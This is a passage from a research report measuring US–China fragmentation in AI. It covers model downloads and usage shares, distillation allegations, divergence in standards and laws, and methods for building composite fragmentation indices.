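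The results are more mixed for larger models. Among models with 100–250 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 4.4 million for the most popular Qwen model. DeepSeek leads among the very largest models. To compare models of similar size and age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below 1.

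China's lead is smaller when downloads are counted more strictly. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. They also left out downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is using. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States had 15.8%.

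Both shares are low partly because unaffiliated users and international online groups had 58% between them. Many of these repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary computers. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model, the download can count for the volunteer or for Alibaba, and Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid. This may help explain why a table in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which seems to come from the same project, gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. The project's public dashboard also uses download data from which repeats are removed less thoroughly. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, a Chinese news article by 龙, reports that Hugging Face's own figure for China is 41%. In all the sources that compare the two countries, China leads, by between about 1 and 21 percentage points.

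Derivative models are better evidence that developers rely on someone else's work. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 had a Chinese base model, up from 10% in November 2023. They relied on uploaders' labels to identify the base models and left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads. The count excludes adaptations that companies never publish, and the share covers one month's additions, not all the derivatives in use.

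Token counts measure how much text models process. A token is a word or part of a word. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, publishes weekly totals. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion. The other 80 trillion went to models outside the top nine, whose countries of origin the article doesn't give, so China's share of all OpenRouter traffic could be anywhere from 53% to 91%.

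Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to cheap, heavily automated use. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) found in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones. Among the nine leading models on OpenRouter, the Chinese ones account for 85% of tokens, but at those price ratios they would account for only 49–59% of spending.

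Ordinary chatbot users chose very different models from OpenRouter's customers. Wang and Siler-Evans used website traffic from 135 countries to estimate that American services received 93% of visits to the major language-model sites in August 2025. The Chinese share had jumped from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek launched R1 that January, but by August it was at most 7%. Website visits exclude the use of phone apps and of models that companies run themselves.

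Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter's figures because its customers are unusual and its traffic favours models that are hard to reach elsewhere. Lambert and Brand reply, in effect, that all the available usage data move in the same direction. Both points can be right, because OpenRouter's figures can help show that Chinese models have become more popular without showing their share of the world's AI use.

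### Where are the users?

A developer's market share is of little use for measuring fragmentation unless the locations of its users are known. For example, suppose Chinese developers supply 60% of all downloads and users in China make 60% of them. No downloads would cross between the blocs if everyone chose models from their own bloc, but 48% would if everyone ignored a model's origin. The Chinese developers' share would be 60% in both cases. The HHI doesn't distinguish between them either. Akimitsu's figure of about 1,150 for the use of leading models shows only that a dozen providers share the market.

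Shah (2025) reports in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* that Chinese was the second most common prompt language on OpenRouter, after English. Some of the Chinese models' traffic may therefore come from China, but language is only a rough guide to location, since people in Singapore and California also write in Chinese.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that in the second half of 2025 DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but little in North America and Europe. Microsoft measures AI use with data from its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices. The estimate for China is somewhat doubtful because it leaves only 11% for all other chatbots, even though Wang and Siler-Evans found that traffic to DeepSeek's Chinese rivals kept growing through 2025.

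The best data on use by location come from science. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for papers whose authors had used a language model in their research, as opposed to just mentioning one. Papers that compare many models reveal little about preference, so the main analysis covers 48,129 papers that used a single family of models and for which the country of the first or last author's institution was known. These are the estimates for mid-2026, adjusted for research field and date:

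| First or last author | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Proprietary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Almost all the proprietary models are American. About 63% of papers from Chinese institutions therefore relied on a model from outside China. When the groups are weighted by size, the ratio of observed to expected use across China's border is roughly 0.7. That is much closer to 1 than the 0.25 estimated earlier for joint US-China papers at NeurIPS, though the 0.7 ratio groups all countries other than China together.

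The ratio was about 0.97 in 2023, when nearly everyone used GPT or another non-Chinese model. As in the earlier example of a monopoly, the market was integrated because China had little to offer. Chinese models have since spread abroad. Researchers outside China used them about 0.4 times as often as expected in 2023 and 0.6 times in 2026. Over the same period, China became less dependent on foreign models and more separate, as its institutions' use of them fell from 0.99 times the expected level to 0.76.

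These ratios are rough. Dunivin identified an author's country for 82% of the papers that used proprietary models but only 66% of those that used open-weight ones, so the sample probably understates the use of Chinese models. Researchers are also not typical of users in general, and their papers appear months after they choose a model.

### Restrictions on both sides

American companies restrict where people can use their proprietary models, and China is the main country affected. In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese companies' use of American models, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations" that help Chinese customers get around these restrictions. The scientific data also suggest that the restrictions don't block all use in China. Nearly half of the single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a proprietary model, although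 some authors may have worked with foreign colleagues or had access through a permitted cloud service.

Australia, Germany and the United States have also sought to limit the use of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over alleged security risks, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Blocking a chatbot doesn't block an open-weight model, so a company in Texas can still run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers without sending anything to China. An access test should therefore record access to the chatbot, the paid API and the weights separately.

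DeepSeek's success in Russia, Belarus and Cuba may be due to the limits on American services there, but these countries are also politically close to China, which could explain it too. Its use in Africa, where Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek is two to four times as popular as in other regions, suggests other causes as well. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't need a credit card, and Huawei has promoted it in Africa. In many places it is the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies, so some people use it without having chosen it.

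### Do developers copy each other's work?

The use of software projects can be traced more precisely than the use of chatbots. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a "fork" is a developer's own copy of somebody else's project. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* counts forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024.

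The researchers compared each project's weekly forks, or copies, with the number in the week before the event. In the series they associate with China, language-model projects averaged 0.143 more forks a week than in that earlier week, or about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. In the American series, the increase was 0.012 a week, or about one extra fork every 83 weeks. The researchers also compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, to allow for a general rise in programming activity.

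They interpret the difference as consistent with Chinese developers turning to open AI when access to foreign technology became less certain. The main weakness is that the study infers developers' locations from the time of each fork, assigning those made between midnight and 5:59 pm to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub normally records times in UTC. If the study used those times, the "Chinese" series includes the whole European working day and the morning on America's east coast.

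Even with perfect location data, a before-and-after comparison couldn't show that the policies caused the change. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, and a popular new model could have increased copying on its own. The comparison with other software doesn't rule this out, because news about language models mostly affects language-model projects. A stronger test would look for similar jumps around model releases that weren't close in time to an American policy.

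The study also searched preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, for the names of five open-weight model families. American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese families at broadly similar rates, and companies in each country showed only a modest preference for domestic models. These differences are much smaller than the fourfold gap in Dunivin's data, which may be because the preprint search covered titles and abstracts, where authors often name several models to compare them. In 2026, 64.6% of Dunivin's papers that used more than one family included GPT, and 62.1% included Qwen. Researchers widely test models from both blocs, but their location matters much more when they choose a single model to work with.

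American patents often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama but, unlike research papers, almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. The researchers suspect that lawyers avoid naming Chinese models, which would hide some commercial use. Timing could also explain part of the gap, since American patent applications usually stay unpublished for 18 months and Chinese models became popular only recently. Comparing applications filed in the same month would help separate the two explanations.

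### Distillation as a hidden link

Download and derivative records don't show the link between the blocs that forms when a Chinese model is trained on the outputs of American models. The September advisory accuses six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. It says they drew billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. Some allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for their developers to share, and switched automatically to another access route when an American company blocked one.

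Distillation is a common and legitimate technique. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on American agencies, which have an interest in the dispute.

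Accounts differ on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. The advisory calls it the core of their strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

Counting tokens would badly underestimate this link. Even 20 billion tokens would be less than 0.01% of a week's traffic on OpenRouter, yet carefully chosen answers from a stronger model can teach a weaker one a lot. The link also creates dependence, which may become visible only if American companies manage to block the link. If Chinese models then fell further behind while their developers' supply of chips stayed the same, that would suggest the developers had relied on it heavily. If nothing changed, the advisory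 would probably have overstated the link's importance.

### Are the models becoming different?

Blocs can share many models even when the models differ in ability or content. A time lag is one way to express the difference in ability. If a closed model first reached a score in January and an open-weight model matches it in June, the open-weight model is five months behind.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is sometimes used as a measure of the gap between the United States and China, because the leading closed models are American and many of the leading open-weight ones are Chinese. But this measure mixes up a developer's nationality with its decision to release weights. When Lambert and Brand compared only open-weight models on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, they found that the best Chinese model overtook the best American one in December 2024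 and that China still led in January 2026.

The lag between open and closed models depends on the test. 龙 reports that by mid-2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was in the same tier as Anthropic's latest model on programming tests. Yet in November Yicai Global still found foreign models highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks, even though Chinese models had far more traffic. Tests can understate the gap if both models score near the maximum, or overstate it if they include only official releases. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* found that the best versions adapted by other developers repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models.

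Differences in content are harder to measure. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) takes a promising approach by comparing the geographic accuracy of two Chinese models with that of one American and one European model. But with only two models on each side, it is hard to tell a difference between blocs from a difference between companies. The study also sent some questions to a second version of Qwen when the first was unavailable. It treats the two versions as one model, but Lambert and Brand list them as separate releases.

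A test of how models answer political questions would need to put the same questions to several models from each bloc, in both English and Chinese. It should test the downloadable weights separately from the company's chatbot, because the chatbot may have an extra filter. Refusals on ordinary topics provide a baseline. If Chinese models refused 30 of 100 questions about Chinese politics and American models refused 5, the gap would be 25 percentage points. But if the Chinese models also refused 14 of 100 questions on ordinary topics and the American models refused 4, general caution could account for 10 of those points.

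Such differences may matter little for adoption. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* takes this view. It is plausible for programmers, who rarely ask a model about politics. Skill in the user's language may matter more. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100, and cites the improvement as one reason for the country's rapid rise in AI use in 2025. DeepSeek has few users in South Korea. American models once supported more languages than Chinese ones, but Wang and Siler-Evans found that this gap had largely closed, so language should now explain less of the difference in where people use American and Chinese models.

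## Are technical standards and AI laws drifting apart?

A company that sells the same model in several countries may have to test, label and document it differently in each. American, Chinese and European experts still write international AI standards in the same committee, but most of China's national AI standards seem to be its own. AI laws often cover the same subjects but differ in what they require and how governments enforce them. It is harder to say whether these gaps are growing, because few of the counts have been repeated.

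### Standards, laws and codes

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to build, test or manage something. Companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires it. A law is binding, and governments can punish companies that break it. A voluntary code is a set of commitments that companies choose to make.

In practice the three overlap. Under the EU's AI Act, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards, which the European Commission checks against the law. If the Commission approves a standard, regulators presume that companies that follow it meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a "presumption of conformity". The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

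A code can have a similar effect. *Audit Cards* (2025) predicted that companies would treat the EU's code for general-purpose AI as if it were binding, because they couldn't be sure what else would satisfy the law.

Late standards can also hold up a law. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and border control, to December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delay in preparing standards as one reason that complying with the AI Act had been harder than expected.

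### From an international standard to a national one

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies. The American one, ANSI, provides the secretariat, and China has a national committee that mirrors SC 42's work. According to ISO, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets telecoms standards, is one of many organisations with access to SC 42's documents.

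SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, shows how a standard spreads. ISO and IEC published it in 2023. Europe later adopted it, and CEN's catalogue entry for *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists British, Dutch and Irish versions. The draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that members of CEN and CENELEC must give a European standard national status "without any alteration". Britain's standards body is still a member, so Britain should be grouped with the EU when counting standards but not when counting laws.

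China has no such obligation. It can copy an international standard, modify it or write its own.

### What can be counted?

| Indicator | Calculation | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption share | National AI standards copied unchanged / all national AI standards | Misses standards that borrow only in part |
| Participation overlap | Countries or experts active in the same committees | People can attend and still disagree |
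| Citation share | References to international or foreign standards / all references | A reference may be a formality |
| Mutual recognition | Tests that both blocs accept from each other / tests that both require | Misses tests that only one bloc requires |
| Double duties | Shared duties that a developer must carry out separately for each bloc | Treats large and small duties alike |

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of China's national AI standards adopted from the international committee SC 42. China had published 83 national AI standards by July 2025, according to *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. One Chinese working group reported adopting two "key" standards from SC 42, on terminology and management systems, or about 2% of the total. The true share could be higher, because other groups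 may have adopted more, but the two may include modified versions.

The European AI committee, JTC 21, had published 18 documents by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. At least five were adopted from SC 42. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists three, on risk, bias and the robustness of neural networks, and iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* describes two more. At least five others originated in Europe. Between 28% and 72% of the 18 documents were therefore adopted from SC 42, well above the Chinese estimate. The total is also uncertain, since iTeh's catalogue counts 24 documents.

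China's share looks surprisingly low beside the official conversion rate of 88.9% for all sectors. The Star's *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026) reports that the country adopted 1,510 international standards in 2025. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Suppose a country adopts nine of ten international standards and writes 91 of its own. It has converted 90% of the international standards, but they make up only 9% of its national standards.

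A low adoption share doesn't prove that China's standards conflict with anyone else's, because many of them cover subjects that SC 42 hasn't addressed. For example, SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes a nine-part series for grading the intelligence of consumer devices, including televisions and earphones.

The blocs look more integrated when measured by participation in standards work. According to ISO, SC 42 had 31 participating countries and six published standards in December 2020. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards. China had 106 registered experts on the committee in July 2025. By December 2025, Chinese experts led two of its five working groups and had led the writing of six published standards. Foreign participation in China's own standards seems thinner. Germany's Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first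 two parts of China's 2025 standards for large language models.

Citations can reveal borrowing that adoption counts miss. SESEC (2026) describes a Chinese standard on AI risk that draws on three documents:

- ISO/IEC 23894, the SC 42 risk guidance that Europe adopted in 2024
- a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee
- a Chinese standard on general risk management

The third is an identical copy of an ISO standard. The citation share would be one in three if we counted only references to documents with an international label, but two in three if we traced each document to its origin.

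Much less data exists for the last two indicators. Measuring mutual recognition would require a list of the tests each bloc demands and the foreign laboratories whose results it accepts.

### How to compare two sets of laws

The usual way to compare laws is to write a list of possible duties and have people record which ones each law imposes. Suppose there are ten possible duties. Blocs A and B each impose six and have four in common:

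overlap = shared duties / duties that at least one bloc imposes = 4 / (6 + 6 − 4) = 50%

A developer that sells in both blocs has eight different duties, four of which are shared. If each bloc accepts the other's paperwork for the shared duties, the developer has eight tasks. If neither does, it has 12, because it must do the four shared duties twice. The overlap is 50% in both cases.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a slightly different calculation for trade in services. OECD's *STRI* (2016) explains how it compares two countries' answers to a standard list of questions, such as whether most of a company's directors must be residents. Each question scores 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. The index is the weighted average:

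difference = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

In the example of ten duties, the blocs give the same answer on six: the four that both impose and the two that neither does. With equal weights, the difference is 0.4, so the similarity is 60%. Adding ten duties that neither bloc imposes would raise the similarity to 80% but leave the overlap at 50%. The OECD's method therefore needs a list of questions that researchers fix before they look at the laws.

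The difference index also depends on how the questions are weighted. Australia and Latvia had almost identical overall scores for how much they restricted foreign architects, but their answers differed on 14 of 63 questions, or 22%. Their difference index was higher, at 0.33, because those questions had above-average weights. The index doesn't measure openness, so two countries that both shut out foreign companies could score 0.

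The OECD found that a difference index 0.05 lower was associated with about 2.5% more services exports when the index was based on restrictiveness scores. The estimate was not statistically significant for the version based on the answers themselves. The OECD also has a database of barriers to digital trade in 50 countries, but a comparison of AI laws would need its own questions.

Software can compare texts much faster than people can. A language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the software calculates how close the lists are. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (2026) used this approach to compare the AI Act with ethical theories. It recommends also comparing the Act with a large set of other laws, because legal texts share a style whatever their subject. Without that baseline, an AI law and a fisheries law might look related. Text similarity can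 also miss a one-word difference that changes a legal duty, such as "must report" versus "may report".

Counting words is an even cruder measure. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted 52 mentions of international cooperation in its American material and 38 in its EU material. This is weak evidence that the United States is more cooperative, because longer documents usually mention any topic more often.

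People who code laws by hand have to decide how broadly to define each duty. *SCITUS* (2026), which mapped 127 requirements from five jurisdictions, found that rules with different wording often serve the same function. It recommends categories that are broader than the exact legal wording, where almost nothing matches, but narrower than general principles, on which nearly everyone agrees.

### Seven duties in the EU, China and California

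The table below applies this method to a large company that launches a public chatbot based on one of the most capable models. It uses California as the example of American state law, though other states' rules differ.

| Possible duty in December 2026 | EU | China | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a hidden, machine-readable mark to generated content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a visible label by default | No | Yes | No |
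| Report serious AI incidents to a public authority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assess the model's risks before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File with a regulator before a public launch | No | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish information about training data | Yes | No | Yes |

The EU and California share four of five duties (an overlap of 80%), the EU and China share two of six (33%), and China and California share two of seven (29%). On this short list, California looks much closer to the EU than to China.

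But several cells are debatable. China's general rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents can apply to AI companies, and counting them would raise its overlap with the EU to 50%. Risk assessment is also a broad category. Chinese assessments concentrate on unlawful content, while the European and Californian rules focus on severe harms such as help with making weapons. Treating these as separate duties, and leaving out the cybersecurity rules, would cut the overlap between China and the EU to 14%.

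The EU and California may also be less alike than they seem. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite research by Gomez and colleagues, who found that the "critical safety incidents" in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, have no direct counterpart in the EU. If the EU and Californian reporting duties count as different, the overlap between the two jurisdictions falls from 80% to 50%.

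The date of measurement also matters. On 1 December 2026 the EU had bans on eight AI practices in force. A ninth ban took effect the next day, covering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

The percentages are only illustrative because they rest on seven duties and many judgement calls. A proper study would use a longer list of duties, have at least two lawyers code each text independently, and publish the cells where they disagreed.

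### The same duty can have different force

Two laws that both have a "yes" in the table can put very different pressure on companies. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend its service, which might cost it more than either fine.

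AI laws also differ in which models they cover. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's extra duties but not California's.

The gap between what rules say and whether they are binding is even clearer for general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues examined these rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. A comparison of topics alone would have found broad agreement, because 16 jurisdictions addressed at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

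Governments may adopt similar rules without having been in contact. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) points out that governments can produce similar documents because they face the same administrative problems. Legal overlap, like similarity in which websites are blocked, is therefore poor evidence of links between governments.

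### Different rules can still work together

One product can often satisfy several laws. If China requires a visible label and California requires only a hidden one, a company can add both to every image. This works as long as websites in each bloc can detect the marks.

Christoph (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that complying with AI law is mostly paperwork, so a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only in Europe. Laws could then diverge a long way without splitting the market for models. Iradukunda (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the most capable models, because the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market is expensive. On this view, European rules could shape the model that everyone uses.

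Separation is more likely if obeying one bloc's law means breaking another's. Suppose bloc A requires developers to give its government their full safety test results, while bloc B forbids them to send those results abroad. Extra paperwork wouldn't solve this, and developers might have to leave one of the markets. Researchers could sort each pair of rules by whether a company can meet both with one action, needs two actions, or can't meet both. The number of pairs that a company can't meet would measure fragmentation better than the overall overlap between the rules.

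### Do rival standards lock in a split?

Standards can outlast the politics that produced them. Once factories, software and trained staff depend on one standard, switching becomes expensive even if relations improve. For example, incompatible American and European colour television systems survived for decades.

Some of the Chinese evidence fits this worry. At the December 2025 meeting that SESEC attended, a senior standards official described a move from an "open-loop" AI ecosystem that relied on foreign technology to a "closed-loop" one with domestic chips, models and testing. Experts from Alibaba Cloud also proposed a national standard on the risks of generative AI. They had borrowed its framework from an SC 42 document that China was leading, but expected to change the technical content too much for it to count as an adoption. Many participants wanted to publish the national standard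 before the international version was finished.

The same episode can support the opposite view. The main drafters of the Chinese proposal were also contributing to the international document, so ideas were moving between the two. A Chinese official quoted in SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026) called for China both to align with international standards and to promote its own abroad. Competition is also normal within blocs. SESEC expects that two Chinese AI standards committees may become rivals. Europe wrote EN 18286 even though ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management, because it wanted a standard that matched its own law.

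Rival standards sometimes merge, too. China, Europe and the United States backed different technologies for third-generation mobile networks, but the industry settled on a common family of standards for the fourth generation and kept it for the fifth. Phone companies had a strong reason to agree because customers wanted phones that worked abroad.

The risk of lock-in probably depends on what a standard is for. A company can follow two management standards at once with some extra audits, but a product that uses the wrong communication standard may not work at all. The clearest case in AI is the protocols that agents use to find and communicate with each other. China published seven technical documents on connecting agents in 2026, according to ANSI (2026), while American companies have released their own protocols. The Chinese documents are voluntary guidance for now, although experts told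 SESEC that such documents could become national standards, possibly mandatory ones. Researchers could test how much the differences matter by giving a joint task to agents built to the Chinese and American specifications, with and without translation software between them.

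## Can the layers be combined into one index?

Research, chips, models and rules have separated by different amounts, but many people will want a single figure for AI as a whole. A composite index provides one by combining several indicators, while a dashboard shows each layer's figure separately. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian national statistics institute, argues for combining them because the human eye can't see more than three dimensions. One line on a chart is easier to follow than 16, but combining the indicators requires deciding how many lost joint papers matter as much as one lost shipment of chips.

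### How to build an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is the standard guide. It starts with a theoretical framework and then covers the choice of indicators, missing data, scales, weights and tests of how much these choices affect the result.

Even within one layer, the choice of indicator can change a country's score a lot. In its comparison of national strength in AI, BCG measures compute by the total capacity of a country's data centres, because it found no comparable public data on AI computing alone. China had 31 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and the United States more than 50, so China would score about 0.6 if the United States scored 1. But BCG also cites an analysis by Exponential View that puts American AI computing power at eight times China's. With that indicator, China would score about 0.13.

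Researchers must also decide how to fill in missing data. If this year's chip figure isn't available, they could repeat last year's, which assumes that nothing changed. They could also predict the missing figure from the other layers, but this assumes that the layers move together, which is one of the things an index of AI fragmentation should test.

The indicators also need a common scale. A popular method is min-max scaling:

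score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Rescaling each indicator by its observed minimum and maximum gives every indicator a range from 0 to 1, but it can also change their influence on the index. Suppose separation in research has varied only between 0.45 and 0.55, while separation in chips has varied between 0.3 and 0.9. A rise of 0.05 would add 0.5 to the rescaled research score but only about 0.08 to the chip score. Even with equal weights, the rise in research would move the index six times as much as the same rise in chips.

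A more natural scale for fragmentation is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected links between blocs, where 1 means complete separation. Rules have no links to count, so they would need a different measure, such as the share of duties that conflict. Including that measure in the index would mix divergence with fragmentation.

### What an average hides

Suppose the separation scores are 0.5 for research, 0.8 for chips, 0.2 for models and 0.6 for rules. Their mean is 0.525. A year later, chips have risen to 0.9 and models have fallen to 0.1. The mean is still 0.525, although two layers have changed in opposite directions. Other ways of combining the same scores give different answers:

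| Method | First year | Second year | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.525 | 0.525 | None |
| Chips 40%, others 20% each | 0.58 | 0.60 | More separate |
| Models 40%, others 20% each | 0.46 | 0.44 | Less separate |
| Geometric mean of separation | 0.47 | 0.41 | Less separate |
| 1 minus the geometric mean of integration | 0.58 | 0.63 | More separate |

With ordinary weights, the index changes by 0.1 × (weight of chips − weight of models). Someone worried about military uses of AI might give chips more weight, while someone who runs a software company might give models more weight. Both choices would be reasonable, but they would lead to different conclusions about whether AI had become more fragmented.

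A geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which makes it harder for a high score to make up for a low one. This doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on whether researchers apply it to the separation scores or to integration (1 minus separation), and the two versions move in opposite directions.

A sensitivity test recalculates the index using many plausible choices of method. If each layer can have any weight from 10% to 40%, the index ranges from 0.42 to 0.63 in the first year and from 0.39 to 0.66 in the second. The range is wider in the second year because the layers' scores have moved further apart, which the mean doesn't show.

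The same mean can also describe situations that call for different policies. Four layers that each scored 0.525 would have the same index as the example. But García-Herrero considers a real split in hardware, with models still crossing between blocs, to be the worst of both worlds, because the world pays for two chip ecosystems and duplicated infrastructure while neither side gets the security it wants.

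Measures of globalisation can hide a split in the same way. According to NYU Stern's *Globalization Holds Firm at a Record Level* (2026), globalisation as a whole has stayed at a record level even as the United States and China have decoupled. The overall index covers flows between all countries, and flows between these two are only a small part of the total.

### An index of economic fragmentation

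Economists have gone further than AI researchers in building a single index. Fernández-Villaverde, Mineyama and Song (2024), in *Are We Fragmented Yet?*, combine indicators of trade, finance, migration and politics to measure how fragmented the world economy is. Their first version, from March 2024, used 12 indicators. Later versions changed the data, the model and the estimated effect on GDP:

| Version | Indicators | Data end | Model | Largest fall in GDP per person after a typical shock |
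| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 14 | End of 2022 | One factor | About 0.3% |
| Slides, November 2024 | 16 | Early 2024 | One factor | 0.3% |
| Revised paper | 16 | Early 2024 | One common factor and four group factors | About 0.4% |

The revised paper still has June 2024 on its cover, but it cites work from 2025. Its indicators fall into four groups:

- Trade: trade as a share of GDP, tariffs, trade restrictions, temporary trade barriers and uncertainty about trade policy.
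- Finance: foreign direct investment, other financial flows and capital controls.
- Mobility: migration, cross-border patents and an index of fears about migration.
- Politics: conflicts, sanctions, UN votes, geopolitical risk and uncertainty about energy.

The underlying data seem to have changed too. The correlation between trade openness and agreement in UN votes was −0.63 in the June 2024 version and 0.67 in the revised one, although the voting data cover 1975–2015 in both. At least one of the two series must have been recalculated or had its sign reversed.

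### How a dynamic factor model finds a common movement

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reject a simple average because they see no reason for every indicator to count equally. They use a dynamic factor model, which assumes that a hidden common factor influences all the indicators and estimates it from the way they move together. In its simplest form, the model for each indicator is:

indicator = its own trend + sensitivity × common factor + its own noise

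The estimation works roughly like this:

1. Researchers give every series an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They reverse the series in which a higher value means more integration, such as trade openness.
2. Starting from a guess at each indicator's trend, sensitivity and noise, software picks a likely path for the common factor.
3. The software holds that path fixed and picks likely new values for the trends, sensitivities and noise.
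4. It repeats the previous two steps many times. The middle of the results gives the index, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

The model gives noisier indicators less weight. Suppose three indicators are at 1.0, 1.2 and −0.1 in one quarter, and all have a sensitivity of 1. Their simple average is 0.7. If the third has four times the noise variance of the others, it gets a quarter of their weight, and the estimate is (1.0 + 1.2 − 0.025) / 2.25, or 0.97. The full model also uses the quarters before and after, and lets an indicator's sensitivity change over the decades. When one series has a gap, the model uses the others.

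The revised paper adds a second level. Each of the four groups has its own factor, which follows the common one but can also move independently.

### What the economic index shows

In the revised paper, fragmentation was stable from 1975 to the early 1990s. It fell from the mid-1990s, when the Soviet Union had broken up and the World Trade Organization was new, then rose after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Since 2022 it has reached its highest levels in the series. Financial fragmentation follows the common factor almost exactly. Political fragmentation has risen sharply since the financial crisis. Trade fragmentation didn't accelerate much after 2008 and has risen mainly in the last eight years of the data.

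This overall pattern is fairly robust. The June 2024 version reports ten variations with other indicators or assumptions, and their results had an average correlation of about 0.95, with a minimum of about 0.85. The revised paper uses a simpler method, principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the series that captures most of their shared variation. The result had a correlation of about 0.73 with the main index, though this method could use only seven of the 16 indicators.

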